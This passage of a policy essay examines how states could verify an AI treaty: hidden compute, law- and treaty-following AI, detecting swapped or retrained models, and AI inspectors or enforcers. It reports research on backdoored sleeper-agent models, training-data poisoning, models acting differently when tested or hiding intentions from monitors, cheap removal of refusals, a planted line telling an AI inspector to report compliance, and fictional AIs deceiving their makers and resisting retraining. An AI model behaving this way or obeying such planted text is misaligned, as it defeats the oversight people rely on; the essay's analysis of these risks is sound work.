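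The random visits in Parshall's calculation would do better if his assumptions held. A schedule with a 95% chance of finding a site within two years would have a 50% chance of finding one within about five and a half months, provided all the sites were running from the start. Inspectors would still have to show that the site was part of a larger project and find the rest of it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause can last before secret work becomes too dangerous. Each side's compute keeps growing during the pause, so a project that breaks away later reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the others less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months. If both sides do matching safety research and can verify it, that rises to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Inspections that are adequate in the first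 year may therefore be inadequate by the third, though the exact figures depend on the example.

AI Futures Project gives a more reassuring estimate for Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. It estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modeling as a best guess, and notes that team members had different intuitions about it. A commenter objected that China could join the deal to slow the United States down, and gain from that even if its secret project failed.

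The treaty's terms also affect how a secret project would compare with legal ones. Under Plan A, legal projects would keep large numbers of chips and continue to make progress, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would be competing against much bigger ones. But under a strict cap like MIRI's, the same 100,000 chips could produce the most capable AI in the world.

### What if the project needs fewer chips?

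Optimists argue that a forbidden project would be hard to hide because computing is so concentrated. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A relies on about 99% of the relevant compute being in large data centers that states could declare. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. This argument is persuasive for the largest projects, but if the remaining 1% of compute corresponds to 1% of the chips, about 200,000 chips would be outside those data centers.

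The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve. Parshall calculates that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s. If efficiency tripled every year, about 740 could achieve the same result three years later, too few for satellites to pick out. If a treaty restricted research and held the annual improvement to 50%, as Parshall assumes, it would still take about 5,900. Ansari warns that if developers keep improving at spreading training over many sites, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect large runs physically.

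A state that stole a finished AGI would not need to train one. A trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 25 H100s. With cooling, those chips would use about 40 kilowatts, as much as about 34 American homes. One copy might not give a government a decisive advantage, but 10,000 H100s could run 400 copies, and the state could spread the copies across small sites that had little need to communicate. So the other parties would have to prevent theft of the weights. Scher and Thiergart think it could take many years to make the weights secure against the most capable governments.

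## Can a state check what orders a rival's AI will obey?

Inspectors could find every data center in a rival state, confirm which programs had run there, and still not know what its AI would do next, because an obedient system's behavior depends on its orders. They could learn how it responds to a thousand test orders, but not which orders it will receive next month, and the people who will give those orders may not have decided on them yet.

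A good test result can be alarming, because an AGI that carries out every instruction in the test would presumably also obey its government's order to attack the inspectors' country.

Obedient AI also removes a check on governments that earlier treaties had, because human staff could refuse to help cheat or could expose the cheating. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program, for example, from a scientist who defected. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi) points out that an AI loyal only to its government would not share the moral objections of human staff, leak to the press or fear prosecution. It cites experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

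### Arms control has not needed to check intentions

Supporters of a treaty can reply that arms control has never verified intentions. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, but they did not try to find out whether either president planned to launch them. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which limited the harm that the worst possible order could do. The INF Treaty went further and eliminated one class of missile from both countries' arsenals.

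This approach works only if inspectors can count or remove something without ending the peaceful uses. A general-purpose AI has no separate military part, since the same weights could help design a vaccine or a biological weapon. A limit on chips low enough to make an attack harmless would probably also shut down much of the AI that the civilian economy relied on.

Some of an AGI's military power would depend on things inspectors can count, such as missiles, warships and armed drones. Treaties could limit these regardless of the AGI's instructions. But cyberattacks and much of the research into stronger AI need only computers.

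If states can neither remove an AI's dangerous abilities nor inspect each other's intentions, they could try to build AI that refuses certain orders. Inspectors could then examine the AI itself for this restriction.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes AI agents that are loyal to their controllers only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its controller and the risk of punishment is low enough.

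O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate each law into computer code, as legal scholars once imagined, because language models can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability. They care most that AI agents obey core criminal and constitutional law, and do not insist on perfect obedience to every minor rule. Their case is strongest for AI that exercises government power, since legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They would require a government to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. They also suggest that chips could block agents that have not been shown to follow the law, and that law-following agents could refuse to deal with such agents.

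Domestic law is a poor basis for a treaty because each government can change its own laws and may interpret them in secret. Neither the United States nor China would be much reassured to learn that the other's AI obeyed only domestic law.

O'Keefe considered agreements between rivals in *Law-Following AI 3*, part of a 2022 series of posts. His example is two companies that agree to share the profits from AGI so that neither has to race. One company's AGI could cheat by secretly earning money and mailing checks straight to the company's shareholders, keeping the money out of its accounts. The other company would expect this and refuse to sign. O'Keefe suggests both companies should build law-following AI, tell the AI that the agreement binds it, and let a neutral inspector sworn to secrecy examine the AI.

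Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the idea to states. A treaty-following AI would carry out its government's instructions except where they would breach a particular treaty. Suppose the treaty bans attacks on power grids, and a government tells its AGI to list the flaws in a foreign grid's software. The AGI would find the relevant rule, consider what it could mean, look up earlier rulings, and estimate how likely the task was to breach it. If the risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept, the AGI would refuse, and might suggest a legal alternative, such as warning the grid's owner.

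The two proposals differ on who holds the legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this idea their central innovation. Maas and Olasunkanmi would leave the duties with states and use the treaty only as a text that limits which orders the AI accepts. They would also hold each state responsible for what its AI does, so that a government could not blame a breach on the machine.

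They concede that today's agents are probably too unreliable for this. But if it worked, a rival would have less reason to worry about secret orders, or to suspect that an AI had broken the treaty on its own initiative because its government would benefit.

### Who would interpret the treaty?

By default, a treaty-following AI would interpret a treaty using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, an interpreter gives words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have applied the treaty since. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts that it largely describes existing law.

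Two AIs could still read the same sentence differently. Training that rewards models for pleasing users can push them toward readings that suit their controllers. Governments might want this, since their own lawyers already look for the most favorable reading they can defend. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states might tolerate small differences to get an agreement, but a difference over whether mapping a foreign network counts as preparing to attack it would be large.

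Someone could also corrupt the evidence that an AI consults. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. A state could flood the internet with false accounts of how the parties had applied the treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest letting the AI consult only authenticated records.

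Another option is a tribunal whose rulings every party's AI would follow. It could decide hypothetical cases before a crisis, so that the AIs would have precedents. But such a tribunal would have unusual power. The United States rejected an international court's 1986 judgment against it over Nicaragua, and China rejected a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. If their AIs had been bound to follow those rulings, each government would have been unable to use part of its own armed forces or civil service for what the ruling forbade. Great powers would probably demand a veto, which would let them block any ruling against them.

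In a 2022 post, O'Keefe proposes a simpler rule of settling any ambiguity in favor of more restraint. This would prevent self-serving interpretations, but it could also stop an AI from helping with legitimate defense.

Strict enforcement is a problem even when a treaty's meaning is clear. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Governments may feel the same about treaties, since officials now overlook many small breaches to keep an agreement alive.

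### How obedient would it still be?

A treaty-following AGI would still obey almost every order. It would check whether an order broke the treaty but, unlike a value-aligned AGI, would not judge whether the order was moral. It might therefore help its government spy on foreigners or persecute the country's own citizens if the treaty did not forbid that.

The hardest question is whether an AI should obey its government's order to submit to retraining. If it obeys, the government can remove its refusals at any time. If it resists, the treaty is stronger, but the government has a powerful machine that it cannot correct. Herd favors obedience largely because it lets people stop and repair a faulty system.

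As a compromise, each government could be allowed to shut its AGI down at any time but need the other parties' consent to change it. They could give this consent with shared keys like those proposed for a jointly built AGI, but each government would own the machines that checked the keys for its own AGI.

The AGI would also have to determine when the treaty had stopped applying. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party can allow others to suspend a treaty. An AGI that ignored this could leave its country unable to respond to a cheater. An AGI that took breaches into account would need evidence of them, which its own government would probably supply. A government that wanted to attack could therefore fake evidence of a breach by its rival.

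### Which model is running?

To trust a rival's treaty-following AI, inspectors would need to know which model it was running, whether that model refused forbidden orders, whether anyone had altered it since the test, and whether the state also had an unrestricted copy. Most of the engineering so far concerns which model is running. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, designed their gateway to collect evidence of what a data center did, and they leave others to judge whether the work was allowed.

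The parties could identify an approved model by a hash of its weights. A matching hash would show that a file is identical to the approved one, but not that the chips are running it. The chips could sign a statement of which file they are running, but this would be evidence only to inspectors who trusted the chips.

Inspectors could also compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy. In a study presented in 2025, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 services from companies that claimed to be running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. In controlled tests, their method typically detected a changed model about 77% of the time from roughly ten answers per question.

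Inspectors can do better if they know exactly how the model chose each word. In November 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported a method that used this information to tell a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly, from only 300 tokens. Such a precise comparison might also reveal retraining, which usually changes a model's calculations slightly even on innocent questions.

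A careful cheater would run the approved model nearly all the time and switch to another only for forbidden work. Random checks would probably miss such a rare switch. Sampling by chip time would help only if the forbidden work used a lot of chip time, and processing an order to launch an attack might use very little.

Inspectors would also have to check the system's standing instructions, tools and stored memories, because a model with the same weights can behave differently if these change. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest connecting every agent to a certified server, which could compare random samples of the agent's legal judgments with those of an independent AI. A government would have to connect its military networks to that server too, and might see the connection as a way for a rival to spy on or disable its forces.

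Even with ordinary software, it can be hard to confirm that the code inspected is the code in use. From 2010 the Chinese company Huawei paid for a center in England where specialists with British security clearance examined its telecommunications equipment. In 2018 the center's oversight board could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the examiners could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks.

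### Would it refuse a forbidden order?

The parties could jointly test whether each AI refuses forbidden orders, with each side writing some of the orders. Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, did something similar in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's models. Governments could run the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides guard. If a model fails by obeying an order to attack a network, the test might reveal a great deal about how well it can do so, whereas a refusal reveals little.

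An AGI that passes many tests may still obey some forbidden orders. If it refuses all of 10,000 forbidden orders, inspectors can be 95% confident only that it would obey fewer than about three in 10,000 similar ones. If the true figure is one in 10,000, a government that tried 20,000 different wordings would have about an 86% chance of finding one that worked, assuming each had an independent chance. The government could also practice in private on its own copy for years, while inspectors have limited time to find a weakness.

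In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a model might follow the treaty only while inspectors are watching, and that this might be hard to notice because a model good enough at legal reasoning could produce convincing excuses for a breach.

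Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal which orders it will obey. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about international law, the models correctly described how to find an answer but had not used that method. Other experiments found that when developers penalize a model for writing down bad intentions, it can learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states might settle for an AI whose decisions they could reliably predict, even if they could not explain them.

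A government could also lie to an AI that sincerely followed the treaty, claiming that the target was the government's own network or that the attack was an exercise. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, their testers had told them that they were in a simulation. An AI can refuse a forbidden order only if it knows enough to recognize one, and the government controls most of what the AI knows.

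The government could also divide the work. One agent could map a power station's network, another write a program to shut down machinery, and a third deliver software updates. Each task might be legal by itself. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that even agents that could see the illegal result might each conclude that another agent was responsible. Inspectors would therefore have to test whole teams of agents, and there are far more possible combinations of agents than individual agents.

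### Could the state remove the refusals later?

At present, anyone with a model's weights can usually train its refusals away. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. In August 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that further training had cut their own open model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero, apparently without making it less capable. A government with its own engineers and data centers could easily do the same.

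Some safeguards survive more further training than others. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported training models without texts on dangerous biology. The models still performed poorly on the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of such material. But this method works by keeping the model ignorant. A treaty-following AGI would need to understand cyberattacks well enough to recognize and defend against them, so only its refusals would stop it from launching one.

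The parties would therefore have to detect changes instead of relying on the model to withstand them. They could do this at declared sites by checking the model's hash often, if inspectors could trust the check. Every legitimate update would also change the hash, so the parties would have to retest the model each time. Developers update models frequently, and a state might not want to wait for a rival's approval to fix a security flaw.

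Maas and Olasunkanmi consider making the AI responsible for its successors, so that a treaty-following model doing AI research would build only treaty-following models. They warn that the model might need more access and authority than governments would grant, and that the arrangement would be dangerous if the model were faulty.

### Hidden loyalties

A model can have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it secretly serves someone other than its apparent controller or changes its behavior on a secret signal. A state could build such a signal into its own AGI, so that the AGI refused forbidden orders until an official gave a password. A supplier could also hide a loyalty in a system it sold to another country or contributed to a joint project. Checking that a model's hash matches the approved version would not reveal this, because the approved version would already contain the loyalty.

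In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Training designed to provoke and correct the bad behavior partly taught the model to hide it better.

Planting a signal in a model may not take many documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents hidden in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed stayed about the same as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A secret loyalty is a far more complicated behavior than producing gibberish, but a government that trains its own model can use as many documents as it likes.

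Inspectors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty depend heavily on what they may examine. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that its researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Inspectors from a rival state would probably also be limited to questioning the model, because few governments would hand over the weights and training data of a national AGI.

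In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a secret trigger that no practical amount of questioning will find. Examining the model's weights can sometimes help. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for triggers in open models, but it works best when a trigger always produces the same output. A loyalty that appeared only in a real war would be much harder to recognize.

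The parties could avoid some of this by training the restricted model together on data both had checked, but they would then have to share the methods and much of the knowledge that make national AGI projects valuable.

### Is there an unrestricted copy?

Inspectors cannot tell from testing an approved model whether the state also has an unapproved one. Developers often add refusals late in training, so a version without them has usually existed, and some companies keep such versions for research. Inspectors could watch technicians delete that version, but they could not rule out a copy.

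It may even be unclear what counts as one AI. *How to Count AIs* notes that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that a single agent is often a group of instances based on several models. A treaty that limited each state to one registered AGI would have to specify whether a thousand copies working together count as one system or a thousand.

An unrestricted copy needs chips to run on, so the parties could control such copies indirectly by allowing only approved models at declared sites and searching for chips everywhere else. Because one copy might need only a few dozen hidden chips, they could hope to limit the number of unrestricted copies but not to eliminate them.

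Treaty-following AI would therefore be most useful for work that a state has to do on a large scale and in the open. If millions of copies ran a state's government and armed forces, replacing them all with unrestricted ones would take time, and rivals might notice. Treaty-following AI would do much less to prevent a single well-planned attack by a small, secret group of unrestricted copies.

Even a perfect technical check might not achieve the treaty's purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify a model's score on a safety test without anyone knowing whether the score meant the model was safe. The parties would have to agree on which refusals would prevent the attacks they feared.

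### Can anyone check that humans stay involved?

The Shenzhen understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions is a useful test, because it concerns how people use AI and says nothing about what AI can do. Suppose an AI system recommends targets and an officer must approve each one before a weapon fires. Several records could show whether this happened:

| Record | What it could show | What sharing it could reveal |
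|---|---|---|
| Approval log | Who approved the strike, and how long they took | Targets and the chain of command |
| Recording of the officer's screen | What the officer knew | Spies, sensors and other sources |
| The weapon's own log | Whether it fired before approval | How the weapon works |
| Results of exercises | Whether officers reject bad recommendations | Weaknesses in training and in the AI |

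The state's armed forces would hold all of these. They would be unlikely to show them to a rival in peacetime, and certainly not during a war with it. A neutral panel sworn to secrecy, like O'Keefe's inspector, might be allowed to see a few, but a great power would worry about spies on the panel.

Each side could instead give the other a daily hash of its logs and keep the logs secret. In a later dispute, it could reveal the relevant entry and prove that nobody had rewritten it. This would not prove that the entry was true. A computer could record an officer's approval with no officer present, much as an operator could mislabel a job in a data center.

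Even if the records were honest, states could still disagree about what counts as human involvement. If an AI makes 1,000 recommendations during an officer's ten-hour shift, the officer has 36 seconds to review each one. In 2024 the Israeli publication +972 Magazine reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person that an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military said that its analysts had to check targets independently.

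If a rule requires only that humans be involved, an officer who approves every recommendation would comply with it. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is a little more demanding, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the department decides what is appropriate, and a rival could not easily prove that the level of human judgment was too low.

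A perfect approval rate would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the recommendations might all be good. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and a careful officer notices half of its mistakes, the officer would reject about one recommendation in 100 and would have less than a 1% chance of approving 500 in a row. An investigator who saw 500 straight approvals could reasonably conclude that the officer was not checking carefully. But this calculation requires a reliable estimate of the AI's error rate, which a government at war might not know and would not want to publish.

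A better rule could guarantee the officer a minimum time for each decision, access to the evidence behind the recommendation, and a real option to refuse. Armed forces could test this in exercises by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. The two countries could compare their overall results without revealing targets, though each would have to take the other's figures largely on trust.

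Even an honest exercise would show only how the system worked that day. In many systems, the approval step would be a software setting that a government could turn off when a war began. Its rival might first suspect this when attacks came faster than officers could approve them one by one, but officers might instead have approved a long list of targets in advance.

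## Could AI systems help to police the agreement?

Human inspectors cannot read every log from a large data center, and governments will not let inspectors from a rival state see most of what they would need to read. AI systems might do some of this work faster and with less risk of exposing secrets. Proposals range from an AI that only gives advice to one that would enforce a treaty against the governments that built it. Giving AI a larger role could do more to keep an agreement from collapsing, but it would require governments to give up more control.

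### An adviser that warns against racing

In the discussion of Herd's 2024 essay, one commenter argued that every government with an AGI would have superhuman advice. Even an AGI that only follows orders should warn its controller if it can foresee that an order will lead to disaster. A developer could leave the warnings out, but the commenter considered that a clear design flaw. So if a winner-takes-all race would probably end badly and cooperation would leave everyone better off, every leader would hear this from their own AGI.

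AI advisers could also look for deals that people miss. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI tools might simulate thousands of hours of negotiation and try out a vast number of agreements before proposing one. For example, suppose that in the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections, the Americans would have settled for five a year and the Soviets would have accepted six. If both had told a trusted AI their true limits, it could have told them that a deal existed.

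But each side would still gain by exaggerating. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both would benefit, unless an outsider subsidizes it. An AI mediator would probably find more deals than diplomats do, but it would have the same difficulty with governments that lie to it.

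A leader who wants to win can also ignore an AI adviser's warning, or ask the adviser how to win the race instead of whether to race. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the group behind Plan A released in 2025, an AI called Safer-3 gives the American president three options: hold back and let China get ahead, race and risk a war, or make a deal that gets each side most of what it wants. The president chooses to race, thinking that China may not fight and that there would probably be time for a deal before a war turned nuclear. In AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another AI persuades American leaders to accept a deal. The same group wrote both stories, and neither is evidence of which response is more likely.

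An honest adviser might even recommend racing. In Katzke and Futerman's harder case, a government does better by building its own AI because it fears its rival's AI more than losing control of its own. A good adviser could estimate both risks more accurately but might only confirm that racing was the better choice.

A rival state cannot observe what another country's AGI advises its leaders. If an American president announced that the country's AGI had recommended restraint, the Chinese government would not know whether this was true, or whether the president meant to follow the advice.

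### An inspector that forgets what it has seen

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI model could act as a trusted third party. In its simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They agree on a model, a question and the only permitted answers, "first" and "second". Each enters their wealth, the model answers, and the system does not retain the numbers.

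A treaty inspection could follow the same pattern, on an isolated computer like those proposed for re-running declared work:

1. The two governments agree on a model, its instructions and the permitted answers, such as "compliant" and "not compliant".
2. Both sides examine the computer that will run the model.
3. The inspected state loads the secret material, such as the code and logs of a training run. Inspectors check that its hashes match the ones they recorded when the work was done.
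4. The model studies the material and gives one of the permitted answers.
5. Both sides watch while technicians cut the power and erase the memory.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a more active version, a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would run experiments on a state's AI with direct access to its weights. Few governments would allow a foreign official to do that. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated this general kind of AI inspection as moderately feasible, after one to four years of development. They warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy and would have to be much harder to jailbreak than existing models.

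One short answer reveals little, but several together can reveal a lot. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one number out of about a million, such as how many chips a laboratory has. The parties would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light. The owner of the plutonium had to be sure that the instrument revealed no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to show green. The three parties made technical progress but never put the system into use.

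An AI inspector would be harder to trust than a radiation detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Researchers can partly explain what happens inside a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Both governments would have to believe that the inspecting model had no hidden loyalty, that the computer running it did not leak secrets or fake answers, and that the material it inspected was genuine and complete.

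Shumailov and colleagues think it would help to build the model into a chip, compare X-rays of the chip with its blueprints, and run the chip inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Today's equipment falls well short of this. The H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee that a job's data has been erased, so operators would have to turn them off and on again. Shumailov and colleagues also concede that their approach offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, because it depends on judgments about how a model will behave rather than on mathematical proof.

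Choosing a model to act as inspector is also difficult. Both sides can examine an open model, but a state that wants to cheat can then practice on a private copy until it finds material that fools the inspector. For example, the state might hide a sentence in its code that instructs any AI reading it to report compliance.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a working prototype that answers questions about a private document, finds what several private lists have in common, and answers questions from a private database. They found that a language model running in protected hardware could still reveal secrets in its answers, so they trained the model to resist attempts to extract secrets and added a monitor that rewrites answers that give too much away. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points in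 the model's performance on other tasks. Running a model under encryption would protect the data more rigorously, but they note that this can take hundreds of seconds per token.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were much easier than those of a treaty inspection. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. They also leave out side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. The United States and China could not safely assume that trust or ignore those attacks.

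A verdict without reasons would also be hard to act on. Suppose 5% of the records conceal a violation, and the AI catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. Only about half of its "not compliant" verdicts would be correct. The accused state would deny the violation, and the accuser would have no evidence to show because the AI's memory would be gone. The parties could keep the material in a sealed archive and repeat the inspection with a different model. But if they still disagreed, a person would eventually have to look at the secret material.

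### Programs that can read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how rivals could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with only one round, which is how Herd describes the race to AGI. Suppose the payoffs to states A and B are as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

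Normally both states would defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each state instead submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then makes the choice. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both states submit this program, both get 3. If one state submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the state that switched gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even though nobody can retaliate later. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

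The identical-copy rule is fragile, since one extra space in the code would make both programs defect. In 2019 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld described a program that tolerates such differences. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average and both cooperate. Against this program, a state whose program always defects gets 5 1% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.04.

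States that use conditional programs must still choose which deal to make. If America's program cooperates only if America gets 60% of the world's chips, and China's only if China does, both will defect. EA Foundation describes a similar danger in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and crash if each keeps going in the hope that the other will swerve.

The larger problem is that the program a state has read may not be the one that acts. Suppose each state reads the other's program at noon, and at five past, America replaces its own with one that always defects. America gets 5 and China gets 0. Each state can foresee the other doing this, so both are back in the original dilemma. They would still need inspections that could detect the replacement in time. By the formula used earlier for cheating, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of stopping a cheat is at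 least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%.

Reading an obedient AGI's code would not reveal what the president will order it to do next. The code could serve as a commitment only if the AGI's makers limited its obedience and ran it on hardware that they could not secretly change.

### An enforcer that neither state controls

An enforcer would be an AI that rival states build together, give the power to stop violations, and can no longer call off. It would go further than a treaty-following AI owned by one state, which would only refuse some of its government's orders, or a jointly built AGI under shared command, which would still need the governments' approval to act.

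In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that rivals could solve commitment problems by designing an AI whose goals represent a compromise between them, then giving it enough military power to uphold the compromise. They think an institution run by such AIs could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Their argument begins with preserving the goal. Later readers of a written treaty have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new cases. An AGI could discuss a huge number of cases with the founders, and the institution could then store exact copies of that AGI in many places. Occasional damage would not matter much, because the copies could correct each other. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong, the chance that most of them were wrong would be about one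 in 100,000.

The institution would also have to keep its AIs loyal to the goal as they learned new things. It could restart an original copy whenever an important question came up, brief several copies in different ways and let them vote, and regularly reset the AIs that did routine work. Finally, it would have to defend itself. If most of the world's economic and military powers had set it up and armed it, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction.

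Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They are least sure that the AIs could be kept loyal, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably. But a treaty would not need to last a million years, and they suggest that an institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades and extend its stability later.

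The states would still have to hand over power without either attacking halfway through. An appendix to *AI 2027* suggests that both gradually replace their AI chips with chips that can run only the treaty-keeping AI. A state that attacked when 30% of its chips had been replaced would have to fight the AI running on those chips as well as its rival. This protects equals from each other better than it protects a weak state from a strong one. Suppose, very crudely, that chips alone decide the outcome, and that America has 500 and China 100. When each had replaced 30%, America would still control 350 chips against a combined 250 for China and the treaty-keeping AI. It would lose its advantage only when each had replaced 40%.

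The scenario also shows how an enforcer could go wrong. In one ending, an American AI and a Chinese AI design a successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The two governments install it under international monitoring. But both AIs had been deceiving their makers. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

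In the other ending, the American AI is loyal and the Chinese one is not. Consensus-1 upholds a public treaty and a secret bargain between the two AIs, which is known to the White House but not to Beijing. It would uphold the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. An AI-assisted coup eventually overthrows China's government. This is fiction and not evidence of what real AIs would do, but real inspectors could likewise confirm that both countries had installed the same AI without knowing what that AI would eventually do.

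An enforcer could be dangerous even if its makers were honest. Voting among copies corrects random damage, but if the designers define a violation badly, every copy will contain the same mistake and resist attempts to correct it. An enforcer built to uphold the 1922 naval treaty might have kept enforcing its battleship ratio long after aircraft had made battleships obsolete. An AI treaty would probably become outdated much faster.

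False alarms would be as dangerous here as in Forethought's idea of automated strikes under Plan A, because nobody could call the enforcer off. If an enforcer had a 0.1% chance each year of attacking an innocent state by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack in 50 years would be about 5%.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those made through a few approved processes, such as a democratic vote. Under the treaty, both governments might have to approve any amendment. But a government that benefited from an error could block the correction, and one that had seized power in a coup could approve almost any amendment. An expiry date would limit the harm from a mistake, but both states would spend the last few years preparing for the end of enforcement. Everyone would also have to trust the enforcer to give up its power on time.

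### Would AI help inspectors more than cheats?

AI would greatly increase the labor available to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to search video from data centers for signs of a violation, and drones from several countries to follow chips in transit. They also propose that one state design a filter to check every request to the other's AI and every answer from it. The filter would report only whether each was permitted. It could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably need many of them. If it had a 2% chance of catching each one, independently, it would have a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200. But a determined cheat would try to find wordings that the filter always missed.

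AGI would give cheating states extra labor too. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 security study that equates the most capable attackers with roughly 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. A state with AGI might use 100,000 AIs, each at least as good as a human expert. Inspectors could respond with better software, but they could not quickly replace seals, sensors and chips that the attackers had learned to defeat. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the methods they describe would withstand superintelligence.

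AI inspectors would also be slower to update than the models they police. Both governments would have to examine an inspector before trusting it, and again after every change, while a government that cheated could use its newest secret model as soon as it was ready. If AI efficiency triples every year, as the earlier estimate suggests, an inspector left unchanged for two years could face a model that does nine times as much with the same amount of computation.

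AI might also provide better lie detectors, which inspectors could use when questioning officials about cheating. *AI 2027* notes that current detectors work badly and that politicians would not welcome good ones. In its story, the White House cannot use one to prove its honesty, because China does not trust American detectors and China's own AI could have sabotaged the Chinese ones.

Experiments could show whether AI helps inspectors more than cheats. One team would hide a forbidden training run in a real data center, and another would look for it under treaty conditions. They would repeat the exercise with AI help for neither team, for each team alone, and for both. If inspectors caught 80% of the hidden runs when neither side had AI but only 60% when both did, AI would be helping the cheats more. The researchers would also need to record false alarms and how long each detection took, since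 finding a run after it had finished would be too late.

Such a test would need many trials. Inspectors who caught 29 out of 29 hidden runs could be about 95% confident of catching at least 90% of similar runs. The teams would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models, because inspectors could lose their advantage as both sides' AI improved. Even a perfect score might overstate the inspectors' ability, because a state that planned to cheat would keep its best methods out of the exercise.

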